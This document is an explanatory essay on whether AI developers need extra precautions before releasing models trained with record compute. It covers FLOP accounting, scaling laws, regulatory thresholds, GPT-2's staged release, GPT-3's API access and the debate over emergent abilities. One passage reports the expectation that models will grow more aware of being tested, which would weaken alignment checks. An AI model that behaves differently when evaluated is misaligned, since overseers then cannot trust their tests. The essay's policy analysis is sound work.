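# Pre-deployment precautions for AI models trained at unprecedented compute scales

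## Training compute and the question it raises before release

Pre-deployment precautions are the tests, security measures, access limits and delays that an AI developer applies to a new model before people use it. Developers, researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether a company that trains a model with more computation than anyone has used before should take extra precautions on that basis alone, even if nobody has yet seen the model do anything dangerous. OpenAI faced a version of this question in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The European Union and the United States later wrote computation thresholds into their rules, though the American threshold lasted only until January 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based instead on how accurately a model predicts text.

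The question recurs because developers keep using more compute to train models, and the models keep improving. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, somebody sets a new record every year or so, and each record-setting model is trained at a scale where nobody has tested a model before.

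### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculation. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token throughout a huge body of text, and a training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and the program strengthens whatever led to good results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and the later stages as those that let it access that knowledge.

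Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues liken the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

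Estimating the total for a whole training run takes two numbers and a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the approximation that most of the field still uses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

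*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which a single A100 at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to perform. The two figures that recur in laws and company policies, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are about 32 times and 317 times as much. The table compares these figures with the training compute of some other models. The numbers for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and for Trinity Large come from *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data.

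| Model or threshold | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| EU threshold | | | 10^25 | 32 |
| Former US threshold | | | 10^26 | 317 |

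Qwen3-4B has less than a fortieth of GPT-3's parameters, but training it took nearly three times as much compute because its developers used 120 times as much text. A rule based on parameter count would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

The approximation is close enough for thresholds that lie a factor of ten apart. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with an operation-by-operation count for six model sizes and found differences of at most 10 percent. Misjudging what to count causes bigger errors. A mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large sends each token through only some of its parameters, and by convention the formula counts only those active parameters. Using all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times too high and would wrongly place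 the model above the EU's threshold.

Compute for reinforcement learning (RL) has to be calculated separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates during RL: 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it. A further 2 apply if a reference copy of the model also processes the text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave training after pretraining out of the total, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to pretraining compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. That advice is now outdated because it predates models such as OpenAI's o3, which owe much of their ability to RL. The EU's AI Act includes this later training in the total.

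### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and one gives 0. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, is the average over every token in the test text. The number means little by itself because it depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens.

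In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The curve is a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The law assumes that the developer divides the compute well between model size and the amount of training text. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent. But the improvement is regular enough that the points fall on a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, extend the line, and estimate the loss a much larger run will reach before paying for it.

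Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers went on to build models of 280 billion and 530 billion parameters while keeping the text at about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, after training more than 400 models, found that this was a mistake and that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The earlier study had used one fixed schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, whatever the length of the run. That overstated the loss of short runs and skewed the comparison. Their own fitted law has three parts:

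L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for a model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. For GPT-3, these penalties are about 0.06 and 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla on about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, or 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gives similar losses for the two models, about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points above Gopher.

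The episode is also a reason to be careful with the word "law". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. A forecast holds for a given way of training, and developers keep changing their training methods. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published loss figures have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025.

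### What a loss forecast leaves out

A developer planning a record-size training run can estimate its loss fairly well, but forecasting what the model will be able to do at that loss, or what side effects will come with it, is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes as pretraining loss falls. Performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some abilities appear abruptly, without any sign in smaller models' scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a more flexible prediction method but still describes reliable forecasts of task performance as an unsolved challenge.

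There is evidence on the other side. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy follows simple power laws in compute, at least under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same pretraining data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in scale and design. This finding seems more important for safety, since loss would then be a real marker of ability. But someone still has to discover which abilities go with which loss, and according to the paper, these can be hard to know in advance.

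RL further weakens the connection between pretraining and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from RL.

All of this research concerns tasks that already had a test. It cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to measure, which is the kind that worries people most before a release. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for loss as a shared measure of progress and acknowledged this limit. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities as loss falls a little further, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki also expects the main current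 methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. If so, tests will become less reliable as models become more capable.

### What can trigger a precaution, and when

Any rule about precautions needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings the duty into force. The oldest candidate in law is a compute threshold. Its main attraction is that developers can work out whether they will cross it before there is a model to test, because they choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can verify how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's technical secrets. A developer also cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, since that generally makes the model less capable. Because compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect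 small companies and universities.

Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, treat compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and don't think it should settle which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary safeguards based on compute, provided that the developer may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Compute is a rough guide to a model's ability and a rougher one to its danger. Better methods let developers train more capable models with less compute, so some company policies adjust the figure to account for this and call the result "effective compute". According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so a threshold at that level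 would have missed them.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do rather than the compute used to train it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. A test might have novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. Developers then use the results when making decisions about development and release. Such tests give better evidence of danger than any count of training operations, but they require a model to test and cover only the abilities developers have named.

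Pretraining loss is the newest proposal. Developers can forecast it before a run and measure it during the run. Unlike raw compute, it also reflects improvements in data and method. Its largest limitation is that it doesn't capture the effects of RL. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the RL stage at all. Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 study, is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

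The other choice is when to apply the precaution. The familiar point is public release, when a developer can withhold a model, limit who may use it or add safeguards. By then, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's published loss chart includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of which the company had released by early December. Before release, a model can be stolen, or a copy working inside the company can take a harmful action, so some precautions have to come before internal deployment. The earliest point is before or during training, when a developer can still postpone the run, stop it partway or secure the computers that will hold the model.

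The choice of trigger limits how early a precaution can apply. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, so a decision about whether to start training can rely only on compute and forecast loss. Pachocki's proposal applies at two points. By the time such models are first used, developers would have agreed on how to evaluate them and challenge their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers would also commit to a limit on development that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

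## GPT-2 is released in stages (2019–2020)

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish its best language model, GPT-2, because its staff worried that people might misuse it. AI researchers usually shared their trained models openly. According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on interviews with people involved, no other prominent AI laboratory was then arguing in public that safety might require publishing less.

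OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of web text. It was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. When given an opening about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics, but it often did badly on technical ones.

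OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

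Shevlane's interviews suggest that the decision came more from staff playing with the model than from any measurement. They tried GPT-2 during its training and grew more worried as its writing improved. One senior employee remembered sitting in an airport that winter, generating fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The decision was also partly symbolic, because staff expected far more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to practise careful publication before it mattered. They also felt some urgency because a Google research team had just mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar design.

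OpenAI therefore acted because of the model's capability, which it judged by eye, and only later used size to divide the release into steps. Larger models generally wrote more coherent text, and OpenAI hoped to learn from the use of each model before publishing the next. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted this plan, which it called staged release, in May.

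| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the largest model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample text from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | First report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, a stronger detector |

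OpenAI's first posts gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

### What OpenAI and its partners studied

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Each partner ran a model itself under a signed agreement, sampled its text through a secure interface, or did both. The agreement barred partners from passing the model on and required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds.

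*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported OpenAI's findings and two of the partner studies. In one, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether bigger models write more convincing false news. They recruited 200 people online for each of the three larger models and showed each person one story. The models wrote the stories by continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and nobody selected the best results. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. None of the readers said they thought a machine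 had written the story, though many could not follow its logic and one complained that it had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars.

OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because it was only a small improvement on the 774-million-parameter one. That is a fair argument about the last step, but when each model is compared only with the one already published, several small steps can add up to a large one. OpenAI had also taken the bigger step, to the 774-million model, with less hesitation than its own evidence seemed to call for. In an earlier test with hand-picked stories, readers had found articles from the full model about as credible as real ones. OpenAI wrote in August that such research made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million model in the same post.

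Detecting machine-written text was harder than it first looked. The simple detector from May, which relied on the frequency of words and word pairs, classified 88 percent of texts correctly when the smallest model had written the fakes, but only 74 percent when the largest had, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The November detector, built on another language model, reached about 95 percent on the full GPT-2. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9 percent or better. If one in a hundred articles on a website were machine-written, and a detector were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, then among 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged articles would therefore be human-written.

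Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from larger models worked well on text from smaller ones, but the reverse worked less well. This is a problem for staged release, which assumes that experience with a small model prepares people for a larger one.

In the second partner study, a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models produced propaganda that mostly kept to each ideology's vocabulary and positions. An existing detector missed most of this text in a small test, but it rarely flagged human writing, so a few flagged posts from one account would still be grounds for suspicion.

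The Middlebury study showed that misuse was possible, but in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of it. Its staff had watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. They saw some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, mostly from people who did not understand the technology well. This monitoring provides decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about state-sponsored groups, which had the most resources to misuse the model and which OpenAI could not observe. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

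### Objections and replications

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, a technology news site, Mark Riedl argued that secrecy made the work look more impressive while preventing replication, and Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Others defended OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse released models.

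The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special had some basis. On a Wikipedia test, it lowered the record perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 18.3 to 17.48, a fall in loss of about 0.05. One researcher joked that the model must be dangerous because of this 0.8-point improvement. But GPT-2 achieved it without training on that test's dataset, and on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Neither result measured how well the model could write fake news.

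The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to settle. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its own work dangerous without also seeming to call it a breakthrough. OpenAI's staff said they did want attention, but for the question of how to publish risky research.

Rowan Zellers, lead author of a paper on a similar model called Grover, made the more practical complaint that researchers could not develop defences against a model they could not study. Zellers's team published Grover's code and smaller versions in May and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email. OpenAI pointed to its partnerships and argued that releasing a model also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Zellers seems to have been at least partly right, since four partner institutions are very few for a whole field. But Grover's email requests were not a secure alternative,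 because Zellers checked applicants mainly by searching for their names online.

The third objection was that other people would build the model themselves. OpenAI had acknowledged this in February but said that withholding GPT-2 would initially limit who could publish a copy and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

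One of the people who tried was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, who spent about 200 hours and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. In June he announced that he planned to publish his model. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, explained the risks to him in a call but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers of more dangerous systems would later need the freedom to take their time. Leahy agreed and kept the model private. It turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

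In August, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, worked with colleagues to publish a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the team's tests, and estimates that it cost about $50,000 to train. The students had no previous experience in language modelling, and argued that many others could therefore do the same. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily.

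Google had again supplied the students' computing. One student told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its chips, which were then the easiest to train such models on. Google thus helped to undo the delay, though it had no particular interest in spreading GPT-2. Other companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models out of regard for its decision, and Nvidia did not publish an 8.3-billion-parameter model it had trained.

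Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept malicious actors from getting a comparable model for about four to seven months. By November, withholding the full GPT-2 protected very little. OpenAI said it completed the last stage as planned to give future developers a full example to learn from.

### Whether the delay was reasonable

Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the episode in *Import AI 375* in 2024. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted eventually happened, but mostly later, with much better models, and with less effect than expected. The most disruptive use was producing low-grade web content for money, which OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI had imagined attackers with skills like its own, but misuse spread once anybody could use a model through a simple website.

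OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2. The model caused little visible harm, probably because it was too unreliable and too hard to use. The delay probably does not explain this, because no wave of fake news came after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model.

OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to wait still seems defensible, even though the danger turned out to be small. OpenAI did not know how people would use the model, and it could publish the model later but could not take it back once published. The delay lasted nine months, during which smaller versions were available. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI did not prepare enough. Clark concedes that it had not run enough experiments to support each of its warnings, and it could have commissioned something like the Cornell study before the announcement.

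Clark also suspects that withholding the model provoked more replications than open publication would have. By Leahy's account, the mystery around GPT-2 was part of the attraction, which fits Clark's suspicion. Extra replications some months later do not show that the delay failed, because open publication in February would have given everyone the full model immediately. They suggest that a developer acting alone can expect a delay of months at most when the model is cheap to copy.

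### GPT-3 and access through an interface

Publishing a model's weights, the values of its parameters, cannot be undone. Anyone with a copy can run the model in private, train it further as the Middlebury researchers did, and pass it on. OpenAI attached a request for responsible use to GPT-2's licence, but Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce it.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, keeping the weights on its own servers and offering access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the company, which runs the model and returns the result. The company can therefore record requests, limit their number, turn away customers, change the model and cut off users who break the rules. With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had to search public forums for signs of misuse, but with an API it could examine what users were asking the model to do. It could also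 widen access one group of users at a time, and narrow it if something went wrong. Companies that restricted their newest models in 2026 relied on the same kind of control.

This arrangement makes the reproducibility problem worse, because outside researchers can study the model only on the company's terms and cannot inspect its weights. Of the release methods Shevlane studied, the GPT-3 interface also gave the laboratory the most responsibility for its model's effects on society. A researcher who publishes a model can disclaim responsibility for how others use it, which is harder for a company that processes every request.

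An interface protects a model only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that they leaked after 12 days. An interface also can't stop a competitor from training a similar model. GPT-3's size gave it some protection, since training it cost at least ten times as much as training GPT-2, but such protection weakens as training costs fall. Clark estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen more than a hundredfold within five years.

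## Abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models (2020–2024)

Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually had to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. A user could write out some solved problems followed by an unsolved one, and the model would continue the pattern. This method, called few-shot prompting, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

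*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares eight versions of GPT-3 that differ in size. In the arithmetic tests, each version was given 50 solved problems and then had to answer new ones exactly. There were 2,000 random problems of each type. In another test, each version had to restore a word after a random symbol or space was inserted between its letters. The compute figures below are estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token.

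| Parameters | Training FLOP | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 350 million | 6.3 × 10^20 | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.3% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.5% | 0.30% | 2.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10^21 | 4.5% | 0.55% | 4.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 8.9% | 0.75% | 6.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 0.90% | 11.0% |
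| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 8.4% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 100% | 80.4% | 67.2% |

The six smallest versions of GPT-3 each solved fewer than 1 percent of three-digit addition problems. A straight line through the scores of the smallest and sixth-smallest versions, on logarithmic axes, gives a forecast of about 4 percent for the largest version, which scored 80 percent. Memorization does not seem to explain this. OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems in the training text, and the model's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one.

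Other abilities grew more evenly. Scores for removing symbols rose with nearly every increase in size, and the average over 42 benchmarks rose fairly smoothly. But even the largest version could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a developer can forecast a large model's loss well while knowing little about what the model will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Pretraining loss is an average over many kinds of text. Three-digit addition, for example, makes up a tiny part of that text, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

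"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gave two further examples of sudden improvement. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. In a group of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after barely rising over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

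Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that because people can type anything into a language model, it may have abilities that nobody discovers until somebody asks for them. This problem is unrelated to sudden jumps. To show it, they asked Anthropic's models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task they chose partly because they thought nobody should use language models for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. It was also biased. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

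Accuracy in this experiment rose gradually with model size, so a forecaster with the right test could have predicted the improvement. But nobody had a reason to run such a test on a general-purpose language model. I think this is the more worrying of the two problems for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because better statistics can't solve it.

The paper also explains why companies build such models anyway. Investing in a larger training run is less risky if a company can calculate how much the run will improve the loss, and if the loss roughly tracks usefulness. The company may still have little idea which harmful abilities the model will have.

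### The compute at which abilities appeared

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Models score at about the level of random guessing up to some amount of training compute, and clearly better above it. They concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models could not, alone, predict such abilities.

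They also included techniques that help only large models. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which examples show the model how to write out its reasoning before answering. It outperformed ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. The table lists some of the abilities they identified and, for each ability, the smallest model in each family that showed it. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

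| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to show its working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematics word problems, with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
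| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These figures are approximate. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so four-digit addition could have appeared anywhere in that gap. The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could solve similar arithmetic problems. Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training methods might produce an ability at a smaller scale, and other researchers soon achieved this for instruction following, using smaller models of a different design.

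The last row of the table covers Word in Context, a test on which guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and did clearly better than chance, so even the people who knew GPT-3 best had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

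### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. In their view, the models improve smoothly, and a strict scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden.

Their argument starts from the loss on a single token. If that loss falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability p of getting the token right rises smoothly, because p = exp(−loss). But an arithmetic test usually gives credit only when every token of the answer is right. If the answer has n tokens and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then

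probability of a fully correct answer = p^n

The table works this out for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

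A model whose accuracy on each token rises from 0.50 to 0.70 has made real progress, but its share of perfect ten-token answers rises only from almost zero to 3 percent. A further rise to 0.90 increases that share to 35 percent. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, by one for each 0.10 gain in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but the curves they calculated look much like the published ones.

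Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gives a perfect answer once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so appear to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3 and its successors, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by the number of token changes needed to correct it, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance.

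Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the expected text, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right multiple-choice option highest and none if it doesn't. LaMDA's jumps in performance on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created an "emergent" ability in simple image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

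*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also warns that some jumps will appear by chance when so many results are searched. About 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations.

In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The paper is more careful, saying that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. The researchers had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they could not rescore the answers behind several of the best-known jumps in performance.

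### Replies to the mirage argument

The simplest reply is that people need the whole answer to be right. A ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person, and a computer program with one wrong token may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task, not just on the mathematics of the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also concede that the best way to score a model may depend on what people want from it.

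The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. If an attack on a computer network requires ten successful steps in a row, an AI system whose success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent goes from completing the attack about one time in nine to about three times in five. The calculation doesn't account for systems that can notice a mistake and try again, but it shows how gradual progress could produce a fairly sudden danger.

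Schaeffer and colleagues show that a finer score can make an ability easier to forecast. To use such a score, the forecaster must know how it translates into success. For addition, this can be worked out by counting digits, but for a task such as designing a weapon, nobody knows how many things the model must get right or how good it must be at each. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

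*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives an example of smooth and sudden change in the same models. The researchers asked GPT-3 models of various sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly as model size increased. But the smallest models did not seem to understand the question, larger ones mostly answered George Washington both times, and only even larger ones got both presidents right.

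Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) disagree with the mirage argument more directly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they plotted abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested the three main models about every 43 billion tokens during training.

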